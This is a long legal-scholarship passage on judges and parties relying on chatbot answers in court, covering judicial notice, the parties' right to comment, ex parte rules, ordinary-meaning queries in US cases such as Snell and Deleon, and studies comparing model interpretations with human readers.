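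Whether an expert is worth the money depends on how much the answer could change the result. In the example above, using 30 years instead of 25 changes the sum by €750, so an expert who charges €1,500 to choose between them costs twice the amount at stake. Using 40 years instead of 25 changes it by €2,250, which might justify a short inspection. A judge can work out the amount at stake beforehand by calculating the sum with the lowest and highest plausible figures, and could sensibly ask a chatbot for those figures.

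This is a good reason to accept a rough number, but it doesn't explain why the judge had to get it from a chatbot. There were cheaper options than an expert. Beekhof and de Kluiver prefer that judges investigate facts through the parties, by questioning them at the hearing or ordering them to produce documents. The owner might have had a warranty, a data sheet or an installer's quotation with information about the actual panels on that roof.

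The court could also have used a minimum instead of an average. It is much harder to dispute that sound panels usually last at least 25 years than that they last 27.5 on average. In the example, a 25-year lifespan gives €1,875, which the court could have awarded unless the claimant proved a longer life or the neighbour proved a shorter one. The claimant would have risked losing €375, which is much less than an expert would have charged.

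### A child-support calculation in Peru

A judgment from Lima shows a much safer use of ChatGPT. On 27 March 2023, Judge Frank Paul Flores García decided an appeal by an army lieutenant whom a lower court had ordered to pay 20 percent of his income to support his one-year-old daughter. He wanted to pay 6.4 percent. Juzgado Civil Transitorio de San Juan de Miraflores' *Sentencia de segunda instancia* (2023) sets out where each number came from:

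| Number | Monthly amount in soles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Father's income | 3,659.62 | Payslips |
| Mother's income | 1,025 | Rule of experience: a healthy young adult can earn the minimum wage |
| Cost of raising the child | 1,000 | The judge's assessment of the mother's list, which came to 1,324 without receipts |

Judge Flores decided that the parents should share the cost in proportion to their means, and used ChatGPT to help with the arithmetic. The father earned 78.10 percent of the parents' combined income, so his share was 781 soles. That was 21.34 percent of his income, close to the 20 percent he was appealing against. After checking that he could afford this along with support for two other children, the judge confirmed the order.

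The arithmetic contains a small mistake. Dividing 3,659.62 by 4,684.62 gives 78.12 percent, not 78.10, so the father's share should have been 781.20 soles. It is unclear from the judgment whether ChatGPT or the judge made the mistake. This hardly matters, because the difference is only 20 céntimos (hundredths of a sol) a month and anyone with a calculator can find the mistake.

The two unproved numbers, the child's monthly cost and the mother's earning capacity, affect the father's share far more. If the child cost 1,324 soles a month, as her mother claimed, his share would rise to 1,034 soles, or 28 percent of his income. If the mother could earn 2,000 soles, his share would fall to 647 soles, or 18 percent. The judge's own figures for both came from experience and judgement, which the father could challenge in the ordinary way.

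Peruvian law, like Italian law, exempts notorious facts from proof. Judge Flores held that a baby's need for support was a notorious fact, but that the amount of support was not, because it depends on each family's circumstances. The amount therefore required either proof or a rule of experience. The same reasoning would apply to the number of years a solar panel lasts.

### Where arithmetic ends

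The Peruvian father could check ChatGPT's contribution from the judgment alone. The Dutch neighbours could check the multiplication in the same way, but not whether 27.5 was the right number to multiply by. A court can therefore let a chatbot work with numbers already in the case and verify the result, but it needs a separate basis for any number the chatbot introduces.

Sometimes the formula introduces something new into the case. Judge Flores chose to divide the cost in proportion to the parents' full incomes. If each parent had first kept 800 soles to live on, the father would have had 2,859.62 left and the mother 225, and his share would have risen from 78 to 93 percent. A judge who asks a chatbot "how much should each parent pay?" may get a correct calculation that uses a method nobody in the case has argued for. Asking it to divide 1,000 soles in proportion to two given incomes avoids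 this.

Many court calculations combine simple arithmetic with one uncertain input. In Mexico, people who bring an *amparo*, a suit to protect their constitutional rights, may have to post a bond while it is pending. In civil cases, the size of the bond depends on how long the judge estimates the *amparo* will take. A casebook from the country's Supreme Court, the SCJN, describes a 2011 ruling on what judges should consider when making this estimate. Two appeal courts in the state of Jalisco appeared to disagree on the question.

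Suppose a bond has to cover interest of 6 percent a year on 100,000 pesos. The bond would be 3,000 pesos if the case takes six months and 6,000 if it takes a year. A chatbot can do that multiplication, and anyone can check it. But if the judge also asks the chatbot how long the case will take, its answer could double the bond, and the person who has to pay needs to know where that answer came from. Lawyers' fees raise the same issue. Multiplying hours by an hourly rate is arithmetic, but some American lawyers have also asked ChatGPT what rate would be reasonable, which depends on the market.

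## The parties' right to contest what the judge looked up

A fact that needs no proof can still be wrong, or matter less than the judge thinks, so most courts let the parties comment on it. Courts differ on when a party may comment and whether it may offer evidence that the court is mistaken. They developed these rules for sources a party can read, such as price statistics and newspaper articles, but when the source is a chatbot, the party may have only the answer to read.

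### Before and after a court takes notice

Under Rule 201(e) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the court should take judicial notice and on what the fact is. The judge does not have to warn anyone beforehand, but a party who finds out only afterwards can still ask to be heard. The drafters expected some parties to find out late, because judges often take notice of a fact without realising it. A judge who asks ChatGPT a quick question while writing a judgment could easily do so too.

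The hearing matters most in civil cases, where Rule 201(f) requires the judge to instruct the jury to accept the noticed fact as conclusive. The drafters wanted the same rule for criminal trials, but Congress thought a binding instruction went against the spirit of the right to a jury trial.

Thayer, like Wigmore, treated notice as provisional in civil cases too. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937). The commission had revalued a telephone company's property using price trends from journals and tax records that it never put on the record. Justice Cardozo compared this to a judge who says he looked at statistics in the Library of Congress and learned something from them. "This will never do", Cardozo wrote, if hearings are to be more than empty forms. A judge who sets a figure "partly on the basis of ChatGPT" tells the parties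 even less, because they could at least search the library's catalogue for the statistics.

Under Morgan's stricter view, nobody may rebut a noticed fact, but a party can still show the judge that the fact is disputable. If a homeowner produces three manufacturers' data sheets with three different lifespans for solar panels, the judge can no longer call one figure indisputable, even though the sheets don't prove any of the figures right. To do this, the homeowner has to know in time that the judge is considering a figure.

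Italian law is less settled on whether the parties must be heard at all. In 2002 the Court of Cassation described notorious facts as an exception to the right to be heard, and concluded that judges should interpret notoriety strictly. Capasso favours requiring judges to put even notorious facts to the parties, and thinks the court whose online research was rejected in the 2017 criminal ruling had violated the right of defence. Since 2009, article 101 of the Code of Civil Procedure has also required judges to give the parties at least 20 days to comment on a point the court itself has raised and wants to use in its decision.

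German courts derive a similar duty from the constitutional right to a hearing. A judge must tell the parties about an obvious fact before relying on it, unless they all have it in mind already and know that it matters to the decision. For example, a judge need not tell a Berlin lawyer that Christmas is a public holiday. This exception is very unlikely to cover a number that the judge got from a chatbot. The parties may also offer evidence that the supposedly obvious fact is false.

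Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, applies in all these European countries. In *Krčmář v. Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Czech Constitutional Court had collected documents itself and relied on them without showing them to the applicants. The European Court had already held in *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997) that the parties should decide whether a document calls for a reply, even if it contains nothing new. Saying that ChatGPT's answer was not decisive, as the Dutch court's spokesman did in the solar-panel case, is therefore a weak defence.

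### A pharmacy's website

Capasso points to article 19 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, which bars a judge from deciding against a party based on information that the party could not sufficiently comment on. On 15 April 2011, the Dutch Supreme Court applied this principle to a judge's own internet search.

The case concerned a landlord who owned a pharmacy and wanted to end a lease early because of the pharmacy's logistical needs. After the parties exchanged their last written arguments, the lower court visited the pharmacy's website on its own initiative and used the photographs there to assess the landlord's request. The Supreme Court held that this violated the parties' right to be heard. They might have had much to say about the photographs, for example that they were old or did not show the storage space.

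The Supreme Court repeated the rule in two decisions on 9 September 2011. *De rechter op internet* (Schuurmans, Pill and Groothuis, 2012) describes one in which an appeal court had looked up online what a piece of software did. A financial guardian, who manages money for someone unable to do so, had bought the software with that person's money. According to CMS, the appeal court concluded that the software mainly helped with the guardian's own administration and ordered the guardian to refund the price. The Supreme Court overturned the decision because the guardian had no chance to respond to what the court found. The rule applied even though the information was about a product rather than the guardian, so a judge cannot avoid it by asking a chatbot only general questions.

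Hoogervorst and Memelink (2016), in *Een kwart eeuw feiten en ervaringsregels van algemene bekendheid*, note that the Supreme Court had already applied the same rule to a newspaper article. They also mention a 2014 case in which the appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch, whose software research the Supreme Court had rejected, showed the parties its Google results, so the rule is evidently not hard to follow.

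Dutch lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers facts of common knowledge that a judge finds online. CMS suggests that the judge should first consider whether a fact is reasonably open to dispute, and consult the parties only if it is. Hoogervorst and Memelink think the judge must show the parties a fact found online before relying on it, even if it counts as common knowledge. Their view is safer because a judge who decides alone that a fact is beyond dispute has not heard from the person most likely to dispute it.

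They are most concerned about facts that decide the case or determine how a party should have behaved. For example, one court ruled that people in Aruba know the ground is slippery after rain, so an employee who fell should have taken more care. Such a fact can defeat a claim even if neither side mentioned it. The lifespan in the solar-panel case was just as important, because the judge used it to calculate the loss.

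None of this protects a party who never learns about the search. Schuurmans, who taught courses for judges and sat as a substitute judge, found that some judges were uneasy about discussing their internet use. Schuurmans and colleagues suspected that judges searched far more often than their judgments showed. Judges have no obvious reason to be more open about chatbots, especially if their colleagues disapprove.

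### What a party would need to see

Courts normally don't have to explain why they accept a fact of common knowledge, because the parties should know it already. With AI, some scholars want the opposite. Van Duin and Rietveld cite an argument that Article 6 requires judges to give fuller reasons when they have used it. For a factual question, that would mean showing the parties at least the following:

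| What the judge discloses | What a party can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, in order, with any files the judge uploaded | Whether the question left out a disputed fact or suggested an answer |
| The full output | Whether the judge dropped a range, a condition or a warning |
| The product, model and version | How accurate that model is on similar questions, and whether anyone can still run it |
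| The date | Whether the facts, or the model behind the product's name, have changed since |
| The settings, including web search and any stored information about the user | Whether someone else would get the same answer |
| The pages the chatbot retrieved | Whether they support the answer, and whether a better source exists |

The solar-panel judgment gave little more than the product's name and the figures. Van Duin and Rietveld add that it named no other source the judge had used to check the output. By contrast, Judge Deahl's dissent in *Ross* set out the questions about the dog, so the majority could reply with a prompt of its own and Andrew Lim could later repeat the questions. But this exchange took place in the judges' opinions, too late for Ross or the prosecutors to join in.

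The judge should also disclose any discarded answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular answer 25 percent of the time. A judge who asks up to five times has a 76 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.75⁵). If the judgment quotes only that answer, it will look like the chatbot's usual one. This can happen without dishonesty, because a judge may stop asking when an answer seems sensible, and an answer is more likely to seem sensible if it matches what the judge already thought.

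A party who reruns the prompt and gets a different answer has likewise proved little, because in this example that would happen three times out of four even if nothing had changed. If ten reruns all failed to produce the judge's answer, that would be better evidence of a change, since it would happen by chance only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰).

Some tools cannot supply everything in the table. According to Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak(?)* (2026), a slide presentation, the Dutch Council for the Judiciary has banned judges from using commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Council's own assistant, RechtspraakGPT, is meant for tasks like summarising and rewriting text. Its model's knowledge ends in June 2024, and it has no web access, so a judge who asked it for a fact would have no retrieved pages to show the parties.

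### Whether a chance to comment is enough

Ernste could have accepted the use of ChatGPT if the Dutch judge had sent both neighbours a complete record of it before deciding. Van Duin and Rietveld read a 2025 article by Janssen and Ortolani, on how judges should adapt to language models, as taking the same position. According to flib.nl, most legal experts seem to want the rule for a judge's internet searches to apply to ChatGPT as well, so that the parties must have an opportunity to respond.

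Van Duin and Rietveld see little point in asking parties about a figure with no traceable basis. They reply that even with the prompt and version, the output would not have been verifiable, because it would still have depended on statistical patterns. Capasso also considers debate necessary but not sufficient. She disagrees with Carpi, an Italian scholar who seems to think it is enough if the parties can expose false information from the internet.

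The European Court of Human Rights has also held that parties must have a real chance to comment. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the parents of a woman who had died after hospital treatment could criticise an expert's report only once it was finished. The expert had answered the same question the court had to decide, in a technical field the judges did not know. The European Court therefore thought that comments at that stage came too late to be effective. A party who sees a chatbot's answer only once it is finished is in a similar position, except that an expert can at least answer questions about how they prepared the report.

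A party who disagrees with what the judge looked up can sometimes succeed by bringing better evidence. Hoogervorst and Memelink describe a 1998 Dutch case about the rule of experience that someone who loses a gold ring with a diamond on a beach has very little chance of finding it. One party offered to prove that a metal detector can find small objects of precious metal in sand. They explain that a court can't ignore such an offer merely by appealing to common knowledge, and has to give reasons.

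That party knew what evidence to offer because everyone understands why a ring is hard to find on a beach. A party given only the figure "25 to 30 years" would not know, because a panel's lifespan can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. A full transcript might show which meaning was intended, so disclosure helps more than van Duin and Rietveld acknowledge. But if the chatbot used no sources, its explanation is only more text from the same model and may not describe how the model produced the number.

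A party can also accept the figure but deny that it applies to this case. In a Dutch case about a postal worker who fell out of a hospital bed, a party argued that the damages should reflect the well-known fact that civil servants were retiring early in large numbers. The court required concrete signs that this postal worker would have retired early, and in 1995 the Supreme Court let that decision stand. The neighbours could likewise have argued that ChatGPT's average did not apply to these particular panels because of their condition, even without knowing how ChatGPT had arrived at it.

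### Who has to prove what

Better evidence costs money, and the judge's query can change which party has to pay for it. The party with the burden of proof loses on a point if the court remains unsure. Suppose the owner of the panels claims they last 30 years, the neighbour accepts only 25, and neither has evidence. The owner has not proved the extra five years, so the court should use 25.

If the judge proposes 27.5 years based on ChatGPT's answer and invites comments, the neighbour needs evidence to get the figure back to 25, even though the owner still formally bears the burden of proof. In the earlier worked example, the difference was worth €375. If a technical report costs €500, the neighbour will sensibly do without it, and the judge's figure will stand although nobody has proved it.

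This is sometimes fair. Hoogervorst and Memelink note that judges need not apply the ordinary rules on burden of proof to facts of common knowledge. Someone who denies that wet roads lengthen stopping distances should have to explain why, because the court is almost certainly right. Dutch judges also have more freedom than usual when they estimate damages. But a figure that is neither notorious nor readily verifiable does not deserve the same protection, even if the court shows it to the parties.

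It is better to treat the chatbot's figure as a suggestion. Schuurmans and colleagues explain that a Dutch civil court must normally accept a fact that one party states and the other does not adequately dispute. If the owner adopts 27.5 years and the neighbour agrees, the judge can use the number because the parties accept it, so ChatGPT's accuracy no longer matters. Many small disputes could probably end this way. If the neighbour gives a sensible reason for doubt, such as that the panels were a cheap model, the judge should drop the figure and leave the owner to prove the lifespan.

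Ernste, Janssen and Ortolani are then right about figures that both parties are willing to accept, and van Duin and Rietveld about those still in dispute. The judge must be careful about treating silence as acceptance, because people without lawyers may be reluctant to contradict a number the judge has just put to them, or may assume the court has already checked it.

CMS recommends that the judge check the chatbot's references and submit them to the parties. This avoids most of the difficulty if the references support the figure.

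### Is a chatbot query a private conversation?

Scher (2025) argues in *Beyond Words* that consulting a language model may also violate the code of conduct for U.S. federal judges. Canon 3(A)(4) of the code generally prohibits judges from initiating, permitting or considering ex parte communications, which are contacts about a pending case outside the parties' presence. The article is mainly about judges who ask what a word means, but its argument would also apply to judges who ask about facts.

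The federal code does not define "ex parte communication." In the traditional, narrow sense, the term means a communication by or for one side, such as a judge's private call to the prosecutor's office for advice on a criminal case. Scher relies on a broader reading. The federal code is based on a model code whose drafters extended the ban to contacts with law professors and other outsiders, so they may have meant the term to include any third party.

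On the broad reading, Scher thinks a chatbot query probably counts, because a web article is the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot writes a personal answer in something like a conversation. The exceptions don't seem to cover it. A judge may take written advice from a disinterested expert on the law if the parties can object and respond, but courts have not extended this to experts on other subjects. Florida's supreme court refused to treat computer consultants as legal experts when a judge had asked them about calculating damages. Tennessee's supreme court likewise refused for a university department director whom a judge had asked about the work of rehabilitation counsellors. Both judges wanted the kind of information that others now ask ChatGPT for.

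*In re Kaufman* (1992) concerned a West Virginia judge who telephoned a medical centre to speed up a case about insurance money for an injured infant. The state's highest court held that efficiency did not justify the call.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison between a model and a person. A medical centre or a professor may have an interest in the outcome or ties to one side, so the parties need protection from influence they can't see. A chatbot normally has no such connection. Scher replies that models are biased because their training data is unrepresentative, but an encyclopedia can be biased too, and nobody thinks a judge who reads one is having an ex parte conversation. The comparison is much stronger when the chatbot's developer is a party. For example, a judge hearing a claim against OpenAI should not ask ChatGPT about the facts of the case.

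Chatbots are also hard to separate from the rest of the internet. Search results can vary between users, and some search engines now place an AI-written answer above the links, so a judge who runs an ordinary search may get a chatbot's answer without asking for one. Different wording also does not always mean a different answer, as the law clerks' reruns in *Ross* showed.

The argument may not add much for questions of fact. A judge who asks ChatGPT about a fact that does not qualify for judicial notice already violates the model code's ban on independent investigation, whether or not the query is a communication. If the fact does qualify, Scher's reading would oddly let the judge look up the time of sunrise in an almanac but not ask a chatbot which almanac to use. The argument could matter more when a judge asks what a word in a statute or contract means, because the ban on investigating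 facts may not cover that question.

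## What a word ordinarily means

Judges routinely look words up in dictionaries without calling witnesses to prove the definitions. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under a tariff law. It took judicial notice of the ordinary meaning of both words, treated dictionaries as aids to the court's memory rather than as evidence, and ruled that tomatoes were vegetables. Judges might expect to be able to use chatbots in the same way, since language models are trained on far more ordinary writing than any dictionary editor could read.

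The most promising use of chatbots for judges is finding out what words mean. Many American judges read statutes, contracts and insurance policies according to their ordinary meaning, or how ordinary speakers would understand them. Chatbots are trained partly on text that ordinary people wrote, which is direct evidence of how they understand words but only indirect evidence of facts such as how long a solar panel lasts.

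### A trampoline in Alabama

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, installed a trampoline at ground level in a family's back yard. He dug and drained a pit, built retaining walls and added a decorative wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell and struck her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only "landscaping", a word it did not define.

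The case did not depend on that word. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Branch (2024) wrote for the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit that Snell had answered "No" when the insurance application asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment. He lost because Alabama law makes the application, including that answer, part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom (2024) agreed, but he had already spent hours on the meaning of "landscaping" and wrote a separate opinion about it. One dictionary mentioned only changes to the plant cover, which would exclude walkways. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to Newsom, but he could not explain why.

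A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word means altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths and fences. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it can be. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, answered yes on a broad definition and no on a narrow one, and added that "there is no right or wrong answer." These answers left Newsom about as unsure as the dictionaries had. He later thought the trampoline question was probably a mistake, because models are better at describing how people use a word than at applying it to particular facts.

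### Newsom's case for asking

Newsom relies mainly on the size and range of the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from more than 400 billion words, which he believed ranged from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. Models can also use context, for example to tell a baseball bat from the animal. They cost little or nothing to consult, whereas a court cannot commission a survey every time two parties dispute a word.

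Newsom also thought chatbots could make judges more open. Judges often choose one dictionary definition over another without explaining why, but he published every question he asked about landscaping and every answer. He preferred models to corpus linguistics, the study of word patterns in large collections of text, partly because critics think its researchers have too much discretion over what to collect. This reason is weak because AI companies also choose their training text, and Newsom admitted he was unsure what was in it.

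Newsom considered several objections, including hallucinations, lawyers who try different prompts until they get the answer they want, and people whose speech rarely reaches the internet. He thought none of them fatal, but one of his footnotes shows how serious the last one can be. In the American South and Midland, a "toboggan" can be a knitted cap as well as a sled. ChatGPT gave only the sled. Newsom's court hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where people might well have the cap in mind. He suggested adding context to the prompt, but a judge who has never heard of the cap would not know to do so.

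He proposed that judges consider using models alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools, and strongly rejected asking a chatbot for a definition and mechanically applying it. He recommended trying several prompts and models and reporting the full range of answers. He also warned that a legal text keeps the meaning its words had when it was adopted. This caused little difficulty with Snell's 2017 policy, but it would with a statute from 1868.

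### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom returned to the subject a few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left within about a minute, without touching anyone. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Rosenbaum (2024) upheld the increase because the court's earlier decisions required it, but wrote separately that those decisions had misread the guideline. Newsom agreed on both points.

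Newsom could not find a dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude. Claude answered slightly differently when he repeated the question, which worried him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each, each time in a new conversation. The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but they consistently described restraint by bodily contact or by an object such as handcuffs or straps.

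Newsom came to see the variation as a strength. He reasoned that people stopped in the street would also word their definitions differently, and that the "common core" of their answers would be the ordinary meaning. But ten answers from one chatbot all come from the same model, so they are not like answers from ten people. The temperature setting also affects how much they vary, and lowering it would make them more alike even if English speakers' understanding of the word stayed the same. Scher makes a similar objection, drawing on work by the law professor Jonathan Choi, and prefers to measure the model's probabilities directly. Those probabilities still describe the model, so researchers have to compare them with what people think.

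The thirty answers also did not settle the hard part of the case, whether pointing a gun at someone physically restrains them, because Newsom had followed his own advice and not asked about a gun. One of Claude's answers counted blocking someone's path as physical restraint, and a robber with a gun arguably does something similar. Rosenbaum had already concluded from ordinary dictionaries that the restraint must act on the body. The chatbots' answers made Newsom somewhat more confident in a reading that all three judges already preferred.

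### Usage as a fact and meaning as law

How people use a word is a fact, and when a court relies on it to interpret a statute, it is a legislative fact, which Rule 201 does not regulate. The Supreme Court called this judicial notice in *Nix*, but that was decades before Davis distinguished legislative from adjudicative facts. What the statute means is a question of law that usage only partly answers.

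In *Deleon*, all three judges thought their court had misunderstood the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", but they had to follow its earlier decisions. A precedent can settle what those words mean in law, even if ordinary speakers would disagree, but it cannot settle a fact such as how much rain fell in Utrecht last Tuesday.

A contract is different because, if its words are ambiguous, a court may need evidence of what the particular parties meant, which is much closer to an adjudicative fact. Snell's answer on the application form was better evidence of what his policy covered than any account of how Americans generally use "landscaping".

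Rule 201 does not cover legislative facts or questions of law, so the right to a hearing that it gives the parties does not extend to them either. Parties normally discuss the meaning of words in their written arguments. Snell's lawyers had offered definitions from several sources, including Dictionary.com and Wikipedia, and the insurer could reply to them. Neither opinion mentions giving the parties a chance to reply to ChatGPT's definition. That did no harm, because the definition did not affect the result. If it had, the insurer would surely have wanted to point out that Bard's answer was less certain.

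A judge who relies on a dictionary that nobody cited creates a smaller problem than one who relies on a chatbot, because the losing party can open the same dictionary and find the definitions the judge passed over. With a chatbot, the party needs to see the prompts and answers, preferably before the decision. This disclosure is just as important when the question is called one of law. The federal rule that lets parties respond to an outside legal expert's advice would be a sensible model, even if Scher is wrong to treat a chatbot query as a private conversation.

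### Testing models against judges

Scher tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on eight Ninth Circuit cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had decided whether a legal text was ambiguous. For each case, Scher used Claude to write 100 versions of a question about the text, and GPT-4 Turbo answered each with a number from 0 (a confident no) to 100 (a confident yes). Scher generally took an average near either end of the scale to mean that the text was clear.

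The model differed from the court in four of the eight cases, though one passage of the article gives the number as three. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate of disagreement, since four out of eight is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent.

The count also omits some details. In a tax case, *United States v. Paulson*, the court and the model both found the text clear but read it in opposite ways. In a dispute over Amazon workers' pay, the model's average of 66 matched the court's finding of ambiguity, but only because its answers varied between a confident yes, a confident no and 50 as the wording changed.

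Judges are also an odd standard for ordinary meaning, because they rely on more than ordinary English to interpret a text. In *Toledo v. Kolc*, the court had to decide whether an extradition treaty's phrase "charged with" required formal charges. It looked at other provisions and similar treaties, whereas Scher's sample prompt contained little more than the phrase itself. The model may have disagreed with the court because it had too little information, rather than because it understood English poorly.

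### Testing models against ordinary readers

Comparing models with ordinary people is a better test of Newsom's idea. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes that about 1,300 Americans had already judged, an average of 30 per dispute. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, phrasing the question in nine ways. Most of the models were small, and three gave the same answer for all 138 disputes when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

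GPT-4 did much better. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 disputes, though to all nine in only five. Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered.

GPT-4's agreement with people matters more. On the plain question, its probabilities predicted the majority's answer in 83 percent of disputes, after the researchers had used the survey results to choose the dividing line between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 percent. Purushothama and colleagues think one mistake in six is too many for a court.

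In one of the disputes, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people did. The prompt asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", which a bathtub surely is, but the people may have been thinking that paint is not water. A judge who asks about the wrong word in a policy could get a misleading answer in the same way.

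Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study by Martínez, who used real American cases about ordinary meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of the questions, which Martínez considered at least as good as the courts' record. The two studies found similar accuracy but judged it against different benchmarks. An error rate of about one in five is more alarming if the court could use a survey instead than if it would otherwise rely on one judge's intuition.

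Newer models have fixed part of the problem. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up study by Petersen and others found that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly robust to rewording but still did not track human judgements well. Prompt sensitivity was easier to demonstrate, but critics who rely mainly on it will have a weaker argument as models improve. The mismatch with human judgements is the more serious objection, and it may persist because a model that works carefully through every clause of a policy is not reading it like an ordinary policyholder.

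Scher reports that Choi put the same questions about ordinary meaning to eight models and 1,007 people. Agreement among the models was close to zero (0.051), and agreement among the people was higher but still low (0.285). Some disputed words may have no single ordinary meaning for a model to find.

### What the linguists object to

Using a word well and explaining how people use it are different skills. Newsom assumed that a model trained on ordinary usage can report on that usage, which *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes as the rationale for handing difficult questions of interpretation to chatbots. But Purushothama and colleagues think that a chatbot asked what "landscaping" means probably imitates or summarises dictionary entries, textbooks and online discussions about language. It does not search its training data and count how people used the word.

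If Purushothama and colleagues are right, a chatbot's definition may be partly a reworded dictionary definition. In *Deleon*, Newsom was reassured that the chatbots agreed with the reading Rosenbaum had pieced together from dictionaries, but this agreement is weaker evidence if the chatbots had learned from dictionaries too. Even so, as they accept, a model that accurately summarised ordinary people's opinions about meaning could be useful, however it did so. Surveys can test whether models do this, and the results so far are mediocre.

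*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that Newsom's method assumes there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Its example is whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park. Engel and McAdams had tested GPT on the same imaginary rule, in a study that *Judge AI* (2026) also mentions. Newsom took from their work the idea of asking a model the same question many times and recording how often the output is yes. This would at least show when the answers differ, but the percentage is useful only if it is close to the share of people who would say yes.

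Other critics argue that no experiment can show whether a model interprets a legal text correctly, because nobody has an independent record of the right answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) addressed this problem by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking laypeople, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, while lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent.

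This is the best evidence that models can recover what people meant from what they wrote. But it tests missing terms rather than disputed words, and when the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time, though they still beat every human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. Those expectations help with typical contracts, but a party in court may be arguing that its contract was not typical. Arbel and Hoffman would let courts weigh a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest, and let parties choose a model in advance in the contract.

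### From words to the world

Newsom's argument is much stronger for words than for other facts, because usage determines ordinary meaning. If nearly all English speakers called a sunken trampoline "landscaping", it would be landscaping in the ordinary sense. Even a mistaken use of a word can eventually become its meaning if it is widespread. How long solar panels last doesn't depend on what people say about them, so nearly every website could give a figure of 25 years and be wrong.

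Newsom came close to making this distinction. He thought hallucinations were most worrying when someone asks "a specific question that has a specific answer", and less so when someone asks generally what a word means. Most facts that a judge might want to notice are answers to specific questions. *Ross* cites *Snell*, but Judge Deahl's question about the hot car concerned the effect of heat on a dog, not what anyone means by "harmful". Deahl also asked ChatGPT to judge a particular set of facts, which Newsom had advised against even when the question is about a word's meaning.

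For many facts, judges also have better sources than a language model, such as official records. No such record exists of what Americans mean by "landscaping", and a proper survey is rarely practical, so a model's imperfect summary of usage may be worth consulting alongside dictionaries.

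## Chatbot answers put forward by parties, lawyers and experts

Parties, lawyers and experts, as well as judges, have brought chatbot answers into court. A claimant has filed a ChatGPT conversation to support an application, a law firm has cited ChatGPT to justify its fees, and an expert has used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. None of them persuaded the court, mainly because nobody could show how the chatbot had arrived at its answer.

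### Asking for notice and offering evidence

Suppose the owner of some solar panels prints out a ChatGPT conversation that gives their lifespan as 30 years. The owner could ask the court to take judicial notice of the figure, or could offer the printout as evidence of it. In an American federal court, the two requests differ as follows:

| | Judicial notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A party, or the judge alone | Normally a party |
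| What the court must find | Nobody can reasonably dispute the fact | The item is relevant and genuine and, if it is expert evidence, reliable |
| When the other side can respond | Sometimes only after the court has taken notice | Normally before the court decides, with objections and contrary evidence |
| Effect on a civil jury | The jury must accept the fact | The jury may reject the evidence |

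A party who offers an item as evidence has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the item genuine. The owner could probably meet this standard by testifying that they typed the question into the chatbot and printed the reply. That testimony would show that the conversation took place, but not that the chatbot was right about how long solar panels last.

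Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction because it lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it "produces an accurate result". The *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), prepared for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes a case in which little proof was enough. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had gone missing tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by posting it to her brother. She then posted it to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that the woman could not explain how the device worked, but the Eighth Circuit accepted her testimony as a sufficient foundation.

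Her test made sense for a tracker, because she could find out whether the envelope had reached her brother. A similar test of a chatbot would show much less, because ChatGPT might correctly name ten capital cities and still be wrong about solar panels.

Rule 702 separately requires expert testimony to be reliable. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. In that case, the only witness may be someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

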